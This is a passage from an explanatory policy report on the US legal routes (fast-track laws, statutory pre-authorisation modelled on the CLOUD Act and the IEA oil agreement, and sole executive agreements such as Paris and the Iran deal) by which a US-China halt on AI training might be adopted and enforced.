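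If Congress can't forbid the President to talk to China, by the same reasoning it can't require such talks. A President who signed a law ordering halt talks could treat the order as advice, and a court would be unlikely to intervene. Members of Congress still propose such orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of the U.S. Trade Representative* (2026) lists a House bill that would require trade talks with Latin American and Caribbean partners and a Senate bill that would require talks on critical minerals. In practice, a President who dislikes the talks could also hold a meeting and let it fail.

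Trade promotion authority avoids the constitutional problem because it offers the President a quick vote in Congress if the talks follow Congress's objectives. The Congressional Research Service explains that the President could negotiate trade agreements without it, and that its conditions work as an incentive. If the talks don't follow the objectives, the President can still submit the agreement under ordinary rules. Congress can also still refuse to change the law afterwards, as it did with Johnson.

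The offer of a guaranteed vote helps only if the President wants an agreement. In 2027, Congress could pass a generous fast-track law for a halt, but it would achieve nothing if Trump chose not to negotiate with China. The next President could still use the law unless Congress had set it to expire before then.

### The lapse in 2021 and the votes behind it

The 2015 authority expired on July 1, 2021. President Biden did not ask Congress to renew it during his first two years, and a 2022 Senate bill that would have directed certain negotiations under similar procedures did not become law. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the 2015 law as the most recent one, and no renewal seems to have come close to passing since. Presidents of both parties have made narrower trade deals without asking Congress to approve them, which has reduced the pressure for a new law.

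The authority also lapsed earlier, from 1994 to 2002 and from 2007 to 2015. Presidents have been able to sign new agreements with a promise of fast track for only about 11 of the nearly 33 years since April 1994.

| Year | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 323–36 | 72–4 | Created fast track |
| 1979 | 395–7 | 90–4 | Extended |
| 1984 | 386–1 | 96–0 | Widened to agreements with single countries |
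| 1988 | 376–45 | 85–11 | Renewed |
| 1993 | 295–126 | 76–16 | Extended for one set of talks |
| 1998 | 180–243 | No vote | Failed |
| 2002 | 215–212 | 64–34 | Renewed |
| 2015 | 218–208 | 60–38 | Renewed |

The votes became close once trade agreements began to affect more domestic law and the parties disagreed about what the objectives should include. Many Democrats wanted enforceable labor and environmental standards, which many Republicans did not want. An early version of the 2002 law passed the House 215 to 214.

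In June 2015 the House voted 219 to 211 for fast track but rejected a program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. The package failed because the procedure that day required both to pass. Six days later House leaders brought fast track back without the program, attached to an unrelated bill, and it passed.

Opponents of trade agreements fight fast-track laws hard because, once such a law passes, an agreement needs only a majority in each house, and opponents have usually lost those later votes. For the same reason, AI companies and senators who opposed a halt would probably treat a vote on fast track for a halt as a vote on the halt itself.

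The fast-track law would itself have to pass under the Senate's ordinary rules, so it would generally need 60 votes, as many as a joint resolution approving a finished halt agreement. If the standby text already existed, the 60 senators willing to promise it a quick vote could approve it instead. A separate fast-track law would therefore be most useful while the two governments were still negotiating, to persuade China that Congress would vote on whatever text they agreed on.

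## Agreements authorized by statute before they are made: data access and oil emergencies

Tariff proclamation authority works because Congress can limit a tariff cut with a number. In other fields, Congress has authorized agreements in advance by describing them in words, sometimes very loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) points out that the Foreign Assistance Act lets the President provide military aid "on such terms and conditions as he may determine". The CLOUD Act of 2018, by contrast, authorizes agreements on access to electronic data only if they meet detailed requirements. A halt law that left the agreement's wording to negotiators would have to resemble the CLOUD Act, since few members of Congress would let a President close data centers on whatever terms he chose.

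The members of the International Energy Program of 1974 wrote a complete oil-sharing agreement, including the voting weights, but its main duties apply only during a shortage. It is probably the closest to a standby text of any agreement now in force.

### The CLOUD Act and the agreement with Britain

American companies store much of the email and chat that British police want as evidence, but American law used to bar the companies from giving the contents directly to a foreign government. British police had to request them through the US Justice Department, which could take most of a year. The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) lifts the ban for countries that have made a qualifying agreement with the United States.

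The Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's concurrence, must certify that an agreement meets the act's criteria. The partner country's law must robustly protect privacy and civil liberties. Its orders must concern serious crimes, identify a specific person or account, avoid targeting Americans, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. Congress then has 180 days to reject the agreement. If it does nothing, the agreement can take effect.

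Britain was the first partner:

| Step | Date | Days since signature |
|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act becomes law | March 23, 2018 | – |
| The two governments sign the agreement | October 3, 2019 | 0 |
| The 180-day review begins | January 2020 | About 100 |
| The review ends with no resolution against the agreement | July 2020 | About 280 |
| The agreement enters into force | October 3, 2022 | 1,096 |

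Congress never voted on the agreement. Its review took 180 of the 1,096 days. More than two years passed after the review ended, largely while the governments settled practical matters such as how British agencies would handle Americans' data. A halt agreement could be delayed in the same way. Even with Congress's approval, the two governments would need working procedures for inspectors, chip registers and trade secrets, and they would have to write these before the crisis too.

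The 180-day review also sets the earliest date on which an agreement can take effect, whereas fast track sets a deadline for Congress to vote. The President can't shorten this period, even if nobody in Congress objects. A halt law with the same waiting period would be useless in an emergency unless the period had already ended.

The CLOUD Act bars courts from reviewing the Attorney General's certification, and a similar clause would help protect a halt from lawsuits. A company could still argue that the halt law was unconstitutional, but it could not ask a judge to decide whether China's inspection regime was good enough.

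Congress has little role after an agreement takes effect. The Attorney General must renew the certification every five years and report to Congress. In February 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to users' encrypted backups. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Andy Biggs wrote to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, urging her to put pressure on the British government. Gabbard replied that government lawyers were studying how the order affected the CLOUD Act agreement with Britain. Congress could have ended the agreement by statute, but individual members could do little beyond writing letters and holding hearings.

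### Nuclear cooperation agreements

Agreements on civil nuclear trade follow a similar path. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act lists nine conditions for them, including international safeguards on the partner's nuclear material and a requirement that the partner get American consent before reprocessing fuel. A "123 agreement" that meets every condition can take effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. If the President exempts an agreement from one of the conditions, Congress has to approve it. Congress did so in 2008 for India, which keeps some of its nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors.

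The United States has signed two of these agreements with China. The Reagan administration signed the first in July 1985, and Congress approved it that December but barred nuclear exports until the President had certified several things about China's conduct. No President made those certifications until January 1998. The Obama administration signed a replacement in April 2015. Congress let the review period run out, and the agreement took effect that October, about six and a half months after signature.

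So Congress has allowed a binding agreement with China on a sensitive technology to take effect without a vote. But American companies had reason to support the 2015 agreement because it let them keep selling reactors and parts, whereas a halt would take away AI companies' main business. The 1985 agreement also gives Chinese negotiators reason to be wary, because China signed it and then waited more than twelve years for the trade it promised.

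### Chadha and the President's veto

Congress used to have more control over decisions it had delegated. Many statutes let one house, or both houses together, cancel an executive decision by a resolution that never went to the President. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as the legislative veto, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa. The immigration service decided not to deport him, and the House overruled it by resolution. The Court held that such a resolution was legislation because it changed a person's legal rights, so both houses had to pass it and the President had to have the chance to veto it.

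The laws on 123 agreements and on arms sales both relied on legislative vetoes. Within three years Congress had rewritten them so that blocking an agreement requires a joint resolution, which the President can veto. A President who has just made an agreement will almost certainly veto a resolution against it, so opponents now need two-thirds of both houses.

In 1986 Congress nearly blocked a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. Large majorities in both houses voted to stop it, but President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate's 66 to 34 vote to override him fell one short. Before *Chadha*, the votes of the two houses alone would have stopped the sale. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the present framework, none of which has blocked a sale.

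Under a law like the CLOUD Act, 34 senators, the same number that can defeat a treaty under Article II, can save an agreement by voting to uphold the President's veto, even if the other 66 senators and the whole House oppose it. For a President who wants a halt, this voting rule is much easier to meet than any other considered so far.

Members of Congress know this too, which gives them a reason not to pass such a law. In his dissent in *Chadha*, Justice Byron White predicted that without the legislative veto, Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing over its power with no check. Congress has found some ways around this choice. A report-and-wait law can require a vote in favor before an agreement takes effect, as the Atomic Energy Act does for exempted agreements. The Congressional Research Service lists other tools, such as making the authority expire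 on a fixed date, withholding money, and requiring officials to certify that the other country is complying.

Congress also has more influence than its record of failed resolutions suggests, because members can apply informal pressure. According to Khawam, the State Department shows planned arms sales to the responsible committees about 20 to 40 days before formally notifying Congress. If a senior committee member places a "hold" on a sale, the department generally delays it and negotiates. But this is only a custom, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored a hold and went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

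### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Some members of Congress want to apply the same procedure to AI chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. On January 21 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast. When Khawam wrote about the bill in March, it had not yet passed the full House or the Senate.

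Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing the export of such chips to China, Russia and several other countries. Congress could then block the license by joint resolution. The department would have to refuse licenses for more powerful chips, and the President could not waive this rule even in an emergency.

The bill concerns export licenses, which the American government grants to American companies, and doesn't authorize or restrict any international agreement. It is relevant here mainly because it would put technical thresholds for AI hardware into a statute and fix them until two years after the administration had sent Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI. After that, the Commerce Department could change them only with the approval of other agencies, 30 days' consultation with Congress and a finding that national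 security would not suffer. Congress might want similar limits on a President's power to loosen the training cap in a halt agreement.

The near-unanimous vote also shows that both parties will support congressional control over AI policy toward China. That support may not help a halt, because most of the bill's supporters want to keep America ahead of China, and many would use a review period to attack an agreement that stopped American training.

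Khawam doubts that the arms-sales model would work as well for chips. That model depends on officials who consult Congress willingly, whereas this bill is meant to restrain an administration that opposes the bill. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied "Correct" to a social media post that called it an attack on presidential authority.

### Hathaway's criticism

*Presidential Power over International Law* (Hathaway 2009) argues that advance authorization has given Presidents far more power than Congress intended. By her estimate, about 80 percent of U.S. international legal commitments rest on such authorization. She finds that the early statutes were narrow but many later ones are vague. Congress seldom looks at the resulting agreements and usually learns of them months after they have taken effect. It also cannot easily take the power back, because the President can veto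 a repeal. In her account, *Chadha* removed much of Congress's remaining control.

She also disputes the idea that a President with a free hand gets better terms. She quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that a negotiator known to be free to concede may end up conceding, while one who has to satisfy a legislature can refuse more convincingly. Galbraith, by contrast, expects advance consent by the Senate to strengthen American negotiators. They are probably describing different situations. Advance approval helps the American side if China doubts that the United States can deliver on a halt. If China already believes that it can, a President who still needs votes in Congress has a good excuse for insisting on more inspections.

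Hathaway would let routine agreements, such as those on food safety or air transport, continue under advance authority but require the government to publish them for comment first, as it does with domestic regulations. Agreements covered by neither that authority nor the President's own powers would go to the Senate as treaties, or to both houses of Congress under ordinary or fast-track rules.

The simplest answer from her critics and the defenders of present practice is that most of these agreements are minor, and that Congress would do a poor job of examining hundreds of them each year. Harold Koh, the former State Department legal adviser, argued in *Triptych's End* (2017) that lawyers pay too much attention to the formal category of an agreement. He would ask how far Congress has approved of the policy, which branch has constitutional authority over the subject, and whether the agreement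 creates new legal obligations. By this test, many agreements with only general support from Congress are lawful. A halt would need much more specific support, because it would impose heavy new obligations.

Congress has also addressed part of the criticism. The CLOUD Act is far more precise than the foreign aid statutes, and rules that took effect in September 2023 require federal agencies to disclose more about binding agreements and some nonbinding ones. These changes help reduce secrecy but don't address the veto.

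The criticism is much weaker against a law approving a finished standby text, and such a law would also meet the test in Hathaway's 2008 article. One of the faults she identifies would be useful for a halt. China would have more reason to rely on an American halt if opponents in Congress needed two-thirds of both houses to undo it, at least while the President supported it.

### An oil agreement with a trigger

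In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and some of its allies, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. The industrial countries already had looser arrangements for sharing oil and keeping reserves, but these failed. According to the official history of the International Energy Agency (IEA), European governments had not kept all the stocks they had promised and could not agree to activate their sharing plan. The founders of the new program concluded that governments would accept heavy burdens in a crisis only if other governments were legally bound to do the same. Sixteen countries signed the agreement on November 18, 1974.

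Some duties apply all the time. Each member must hold emergency oil reserves, originally equal to 60 days of net imports and now 90, and have a program ready for cutting consumption. Governments also collect data from oil companies so the IEA can tell how large a shortage is.

The remaining duties begin when supply falls by a set amount, under the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), the current text:

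| Loss of supply, as a share of normal consumption | Required cut in consumption | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7% for the whole group | 7% in every member country | Members share the available oil by formula |
| At least 12% for the whole group | 10% in every member country | Members share the available oil by formula |
| More than 7% for one member | That country absorbs the first 7% | The others supply the rest of what it lacks |

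The IEA's staff begin the process by finding that a shortage of this size has occurred or can reasonably be expected. A committee of member governments meets within 48 hours to check the figures and reports within another 48 hours. The Governing Board, on which every member has a seat, then meets within 48 hours and has 48 more hours to stop the activation. If it doesn't, members must carry out the measures within 15 days. The process takes at most about 23 days from the finding.

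An activation goes ahead unless a large majority of governments votes to stop it. The 2018 text gives 29 countries three general votes each, plus votes based on how much oil they consume. Stopping an activation for the whole group takes at least 22 countries that together hold 60 percent of all the votes. Stopping one that helps a single country takes 26 of the 29. The United States had 45 of the 187 votes, so it couldn't have stopped an activation alone.

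The founders also tried to prevent the staff from blocking the system by doing nothing. Any member can ask the staff for a finding, and if they don't make one within 72 hours, the member can take the matter to the governments. The Board can then activate the measures by an ordinary weighted majority.

The MIRI draft, by contrast, lets either the United States or China block a decision. If a standby text used the oil agreement's default, the halt would start after a finding of danger unless both countries voted to stop it, so neither could delay it alone while its companies finished a training run.

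An AI emergency would be harder to identify than an oil emergency. Oil officials measure a shortage in barrels, using a formula that governments agreed on in advance, but there is no agreed measure of when AI has become too dangerous. An agreement could set a measurable trigger, such as a training run above a stated size or a model that passes a stated test, but a real emergency might take a form that nobody had listed. If the trigger depended on expert judgment instead, both governments would probably insist on the power to veto the experts' decision.

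### How the United States joined

The agreement applied provisionally from the day of signature, "to the extent possible not inconsistent with their legislation", so the IEA could start work at once while each country went through its own approval process. The members had expected approval to take six months or more, and it took about fourteen months for enough of them to consent to bring the agreement into force. Verdragenbank's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Italy consented only in 1978 and Turkey only in 1981.

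Provisional application was enough because no serious shortage occurred in those months. If one had occurred, a government could lawfully have refused to share oil on the grounds that its legislation didn't allow it. A halt agreement with the same clause would let the United States avoid its main duty until Congress banned the training.

President Ford's administration treated the program as an executive agreement and did not ask the Senate for its consent, but it needed Congress to provide the domestic powers. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act became law on December 22, 1975, and the United States consented to be bound 18 days later, on January 9, 1976. U.S. consent brought the agreement to the required number of members, and it entered into force on January 19.

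The U.S. Code's *Congressional statement of purpose* lists the act's first aim as giving the President specific authority to fulfill American obligations under the program. But the Code's *Relationship between standby emergency authorities and international energy program* bars anyone from treating the act as "advice and consent, ratification, endorsement, or other form of congressional approval" of the program's terms. Congress therefore supplied the means of carrying out an agreement the President made, and the program is not a true case of an agreement authorized by statute in advance.

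This arrangement might appeal to lawmakers willing to give a President emergency powers over data centers but not to vote for a deal with China. Voteview's *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 604* records a vote of 58 to 40 for the 1975 act, eight short of two-thirds. The act also dealt with domestic energy policy, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of the oil agreement. But if the 1961 arms control law covered the halt, a statute that expressly refused to approve the agreement could hardly count as the authorization that law requires.

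In January 1976, three weeks after the United States joined, the IEA adopted a minimum price for imported oil, meant to protect investment in other sources of energy. According to a memorandum by Ford's national security adviser, Scowcroft, in *International Energy Agency Adopts Long Term Energy Cooperation Program*, the American negotiators wanted to avoid a confrontation with Congress. They used another approach, promising to apply the price only as far as the President already had the authority and to ask Congress for any authority he lacked. The United States could make a similar promise about AI in a crisis, but China would see at once that it covered little.

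### Powers that expired

The 1975 act gave the President several standby powers. According to the IEA's *United States' legislation on oil security*, the President can sell oil from the national reserve after finding that a severe shortage or the country's obligations under the program require it, and sales procedures are meant to get the oil moving within 13 days. The President can also order oil companies to share their supplies with other members. Such an order must go to Congress before it takes effect and can last at most twelve months. The act also gave oil companies a defense against antitrust suits when they coordinate deliveries at the IEA's request. AI companies might need similar protection if a halt required them to share information about their training runs.

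Rationing proved much harder to approve in advance. The act required Congress to approve any standby rationing plan before the President could use it. In May 1979, during the shortage that followed the Iranian revolution, President Carter submitted a plan for gasoline. The Senate approved it, but the House rejected it 246 to 159, with many members worried that their districts would get too little. That autumn Congress changed the rule so that a plan would be accepted unless lawmakers enacted a resolution against it, and a new plan was accepted under that rule in 1980.

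This is the nearest American parallel to a vote on a standby halt, and it is not encouraging. Although Congress had asked for a plan and a crisis was under way, the House refused to approve it once members could see who would be worse off. The second plan succeeded only because it did not require a vote of approval.

The act's rationing and conservation provisions expired on June 30, 1985, according to a note in the U.S. Code, so the federal government can no longer use the act to order national cuts in oil consumption. The agreement still requires every member to have measures ready to cut consumption, but members may use surplus reserves instead, which probably gives the United States a way to comply.

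The powers over oil sharing also had an expiry date, which Congress sometimes missed. They ran out in 1997, and the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-177* (1998) did not extend them until June 1, 1998. They lapsed again for several months in 2000, and Congress made them permanent in 2005. During these gaps the United States was still bound by the agreement, but the President could not have ordered companies to share oil under the act. The gaps did no harm because oil sharing was not activated during them. A halt law with its own expiry date would carry the same risk, so it would be safer for the domestic powers to last as long as the agreement does.

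### Six releases and no formal activation

The members have apparently never activated the formal sharing system in more than fifty years. Sweden asked for it in 1979, but the agency dealt with the problem in other ways. The IEA's mid-1990s history acknowledges that some countries had by then lost 7 percent of their supply. Paterson and Fleming (2021), in *The International Energy Agency*, report that the shortages of 1979 to 1981 did serious economic damage even though supply fell by less than 7 percent. In 1984 the members therefore adopted a looser procedure, under which they can decide to release stocks together whatever the size of the shortage.

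IEA members have released oil jointly six times, in 1991, 2005 and 2011, twice in 2022, and in March 2026, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. The latest release, which was the largest, came after war in the Middle East had cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their usual level. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil had passed through the strait in 2025. The IEA (2026) announced that its 32 members had unanimously agreed on March 11, one day after an emergency meeting, to release 400 million barrels. Offshore Technology (2026) reported that President Trump authorized 172 million barrels of this from the American reserve. Members had released about 290 million barrels by July 22, according to ENGINE's *Substantial emergency crude stocks held in reserve* (2026).

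A loss of that size may well have met the formal threshold, though much of the oil normally goes to China and India, which are not full members. The governments still chose the looser procedure, which was quick. The formal system was cumbersome. The OECD's *Partnership of International Organisations for Effective International Rulemaking* records that the agency tested it seven times between 1976 and 1992, and that each test took many weeks.

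Governments have agreed quickly to release oil without an automatic trigger, but this is weak evidence that they would agree to a halt the same way, even if the danger were obvious. Releasing oil is easy to agree on because governments sell something they already own, usually at a high price, and their voters welcome it. The formal system would have required them to cut consumption at home and send oil abroad, and they have avoided that every time. A halt would be closer to these unused measures.

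The permanent duties have been more useful than the trigger. Members could release 400 million barrels in 2026 because the agreement had for half a century required them to store oil. The equivalent duties for a halt would be to keep a current register of AI chips, clear inspectors in advance to enter data centers, and regularly practice shutting down a cluster. Governments would need all three whether a halt began automatically or after an emergency meeting.

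## The President acting alone: the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal

President Ford could join the oil-sharing program without Congress's approval, but he needed a statute before he could order an oil company to share anything. The same limit applies to most promises that Presidents make alone. A President can make a commitment to another government within days and direct federal officials to keep it, but usually needs an act of Congress to restrict private companies.

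In 2015 the Obama administration concluded two major agreements that it did not want to submit to the Senate. The Paris Agreement on climate change is binding, but its negotiators made its emissions targets nonbinding. The nuclear deal with Iran was entirely nonbinding. Trump later withdrew the United States from both.

### How far the courts have gone

The Constitution does not mention executive agreements, but the Supreme Court upheld one made on the President's authority alone in *United States v. Belmont* (1937). When Roosevelt recognized the Soviet government in 1933, that government gave the United States its claims to Russian property in America. These included money that a Petrograd metal works had deposited with the New York banker August Belmont before the Soviets nationalized the company. The Court ruled that the arrangement did not need a Senate vote and that New York's policy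 against such confiscations could not override it. *United States v. Pink* (1942) reached the same result for the assets of a Russian insurance company. The Court reasoned that the President's power to recognize a government includes the power to settle disputes that prevent recognition.

In January 1981 President Carter obtained the release of 52 American hostages in Tehran, partly by agreeing to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company that had sued Iran for more than $3 million, challenged this and lost in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* less than six months later. The Supreme Court found that an emergency powers statute let the President dispose of Iran's frozen assets. No statute specifically let him suspend the lawsuits, but the Court upheld that too, because Presidents had settled such claims for almost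 two centuries and Congress had gone along with it.

A President might cite these cases in support of a halt because they affected private property, but in all three the President was settling claims between countries. The George W. Bush administration tried to extend the principle beyond claims settlement in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The Court refused, describing claims settlement as a narrow practice with an unusually long history. Presidents have no comparable history of closing private research laboratories by agreement with another country.

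AI companies could also rely on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he argued would leave the army short of weapons. Within two months, the Supreme Court held that he needed authority from Congress.

Truman could not cite an agreement with another government, but having one might not have helped. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an agreement meant to keep imported potatoes from being sold as food in the United States, because the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce. The Congressional Research Service cautions that the government had also ignored a procedure Congress had set for such cases, so the court might have ruled the same way without deciding the constitutional question.

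### What a President could promise about AI

A President could stop AI training in federal laboratories and tell agencies not to buy models trained above a certain size, within the terms of existing contracts and spending laws. The President could also share test results, allow Chinese visitors into government facilities and refuse export licenses for chips. If the promise to China limited military AI in a significant way, the 1961 arms control law might still require a vote.

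This would leave out most of the training a halt is meant to stop, since private companies train the leading models. The emergency statute that helped Carter covers property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest, so it fits poorly with an American company using its own chips in Texas. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A duty to report is also much easier to defend in court than a ban.

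A President could ask the companies to stop voluntarily. In the early 1970s the executive branch persuaded foreign steel producers to promise limits on their exports to the United States, and a consumer group sued. A federal appeals court upheld the arrangement in 1974 because nobody could enforce the promises. One judge dissented, arguing that the promises were real commitments whether or not a court could enforce them, and that the President was managing trade outside the system Congress had created.

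A voluntary pause would probably survive a lawsuit for the same reasons, but any company could end it by deciding to resume work. American companies that agreed among themselves to stop might also face antitrust suits, since the President can't give them the legal defense that Congress gave oil companies in 1975. China would have to trust both the President and the heads of several competing firms.

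### The Paris Agreement

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on December 12, 2015. Secretary of State John Kerry signed it on April 22, 2016, and the United States accepted it 134 days later, on September 3. The United States and China joined at the same ceremony in Hangzhou, where Obama and Xi handed over their countries' documents. The agreement entered into force on November 4.

American lawyers had shaped the text with the Senate in mind. When the Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, its Foreign Relations Committee wrote that a later agreement with binding targets and timetables would need the Senate's consent. The Paris negotiators therefore made the procedures binding but let each country set its own target. A member must submit a plan every five years and report its emissions, but it doesn't break the agreement by missing its target. On the last day, the American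 delegation noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide cuts. The delegation insisted on "should", and the conference officers made the change as a technical correction.

The administration could then argue that the binding duties added little to the 1992 convention, and that existing law, mainly the Clean Air Act, let it cut emissions. Critics in Congress replied that an agreement of this importance should go to the Senate however its commitments were worded, but no court ruled on the question.

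The domestic half of the promise did much worse. In February 2016, before Kerry signed the Paris Agreement, the Supreme Court suspended Obama's main rule on power plants. In 2022 it held that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of such economic importance, and that the Clean Air Act didn't clearly authorize a rule of that kind. A President who tried to stop AI training under an old statute would face the same objection with a weaker legal basis, because the Clean Air Act at least deals with pollution, while Congress has passed no general law on training AI models.

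Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. A member could not give notice of withdrawal during its first three years and then had to wait another year, so the United States remained a member until November 4, 2020. Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, and it took effect for the United States on February 19, 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect on January 27, 2026. Congress did not vote on either withdrawal or on the decision to rejoin.

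A halt agreement could copy the Paris design. Each government would have to publish a cap on training and report on how well companies were observing it, but would choose the number itself. A President could probably join such an agreement alone. But either side could set its cap too high to prevent any training, and a country that exceeded its own cap would not be in breach. The reporting would still give the two governments practice in measuring training before they agreed on a real limit.

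### The Iran nuclear deal

The United States, Iran, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union reached the nuclear deal on July 14, 2015. Iran agreed to limit its production of enriched uranium and accept more inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. No one signed the document. It describes what each side will do as "voluntary measures", and the State Department later told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and depended on political commitments. When asked why the deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

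This form suited the American side of the bargain because Congress, which had written most of the sanctions on Iran, had also let the President waive many of them. Obama could therefore keep his promise without new legislation. Iran's government ran the centrifuges itself and could switch them off. In a halt agreement, the American side would be the difficult part, because no existing statute gives the President a comparable power to shut down private data centers.

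Senators had expected the President to bypass them. In March 2015, 47 Republicans warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next President could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". In May, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The Act defined "agreement" to include political commitments, so it covered the deal even though the deal was nonbinding. The President had to send Congress the whole text and could not waive statutory sanctions during the review. The review would last 30 days, or 60 if the text arrived between July 10 and September 7. Negotiators reached the deal a few days after July 10, so the 60-day period applied.

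Congress could permanently block the waivers only by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. On September 10, 58 senators voted to end debate on such a resolution, two short of the 60 needed. The next day the House voted 269 to 162 against a resolution approving the deal. Majorities in both chambers opposed the deal, but it went ahead because 42 senators supported it. As a treaty, it would have needed the votes of 67. Even with two more votes in the Senate, opponents would have faced a veto.

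Republican critics said this turned the treaty clause upside down. But without the review act, Obama could have begun waiving sanctions with no vote. The act gave Congress a delay and a public debate, and it gave the President a record of opponents trying and failing to stop the deal.

| | Paris Agreement | Iran nuclear deal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding, with nonbinding targets | Nonbinding |
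| Text settled | December 12, 2015 | July 14, 2015 |
| Main commitments took effect | November 4, 2016 | January 16, 2016 |
| Days between | 328 | 186 |
| Role of Congress | None | 60-day review; disapproval failed |
| Trump announced the first exit | June 1, 2017 | May 8, 2018 |
| US participation ended | November 4, 2020 | May 8, 2018 |

The deal took effect in January 2016, after international inspectors confirmed that Iran had removed centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. Trump abandoned it on May 8, 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. He did not have to give notice, and the last of the sanctions returned within six months. Iran kept to the main limits for about a year and then began to exceed them.

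This history is discouraging for a nonbinding halt, but an earlier stage of the Iran talks is more promising. In November 2013 the same governments agreed to an interim freeze that was also nonbinding. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and let inspectors visit its main enrichment sites daily. The freeze took effect 57 days later, was extended several times, and held until the larger deal replaced it. Both sides wanted the talks to continue and could see whether the other was complying. A short pause in AI training might work on the same terms if the companies cooperated and each government could check the other's data centers.

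### Trade deals without a vote

Presidents have also increasingly acted alone on trade since the last fast-track law neared its end. The Congressional Research Service lists an agreement with Japan on critical minerals in March 2023, one with Taiwan that June, and deals with Britain and the European Union in 2025. It calls many of these "hybrid" agreements because it is unclear whether they depend on the President's own powers or on powers Congress has delegated.

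The legal doubt is stronger for trade than for most subjects. The Constitution gives Congress power over both tariffs and foreign commerce, and in December 2022 members of the Senate Finance Committee wrote to Biden that sole executive agreements on broad trade matters interfered with that authority. Defenders of these agreements point to statutes that give the US Trade Representative, the President's trade negotiator, a general role in making agreements. They add that many of the deals change no American law and that Congress has known about them for years without stopping them. Congress approved the Taiwan agreement by statute two months after it was signed, though the Biden administration had maintained that no vote was necessary.

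Some deals avoid the problem by creating no legal obligation. In 2022 the United States promised Canada that it would suspend tariffs on certain solar products, in a memorandum that is expressly not binding under international law.

Trump's trade truce with China shows that such a deal may need little written documentation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced, among other Chinese commitments, that China would effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products. In September 2026 the two countries were still working on American concerns about shortages of these metals, according to another White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Without a detailed text, it is hard to tell whether the shortages mean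 that China broke its word, and a halt announced in two press releases would have the same problem.

### What the executive has to report

Congress needs to know about an agreement before it can vote on it. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress every executive agreement within 60 days of its entry into force. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that a 2022 amendment broadened this duty and shortened the deadlines. Each month, the department must now send the texts of agreements the government finalized in the previous month to the leaders of both houses and the two foreign affairs committees, even if the agreements are not yet in force. It must also put oral agreements in writing.

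The amendment also covers, for the first time, nonbinding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy or that the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people deported from the United States. The department included the diplomatic notes in its report the next month.

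For each item, the department must explain its legal authority in detail, and it must publish the text and the explanation within 120 days of the item taking effect. The explanations often lack detail. The Congressional Research Service found that the department sometimes cites statutes that do not expressly authorize an agreement, generally without explaining how it interprets them. In March 2026, the reports on the department's website went only as far as October 2025, and a government shutdown had delayed the October reports until late November.

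The act also exempts nonbinding instruments that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies make under their own authority, and some legal scholars suspect that there are many of these. A nonbinding promise between the American and Chinese militaries to limit AI could therefore go unreported. Even for the agreements it covers, the act only requires that Congress be informed, and they take effect without its approval.

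### The AI incident channel

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The governments announced this in separate statements. The Korea Times quotes the American one, which covers the channel in one sentence and uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the same two steps but uses the term AI, and separately mentions a memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries intend to sign. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.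 Neither government appears to have published a joint text or called the channel binding, so it is probably a nonbinding instrument, or just a promise to create one.

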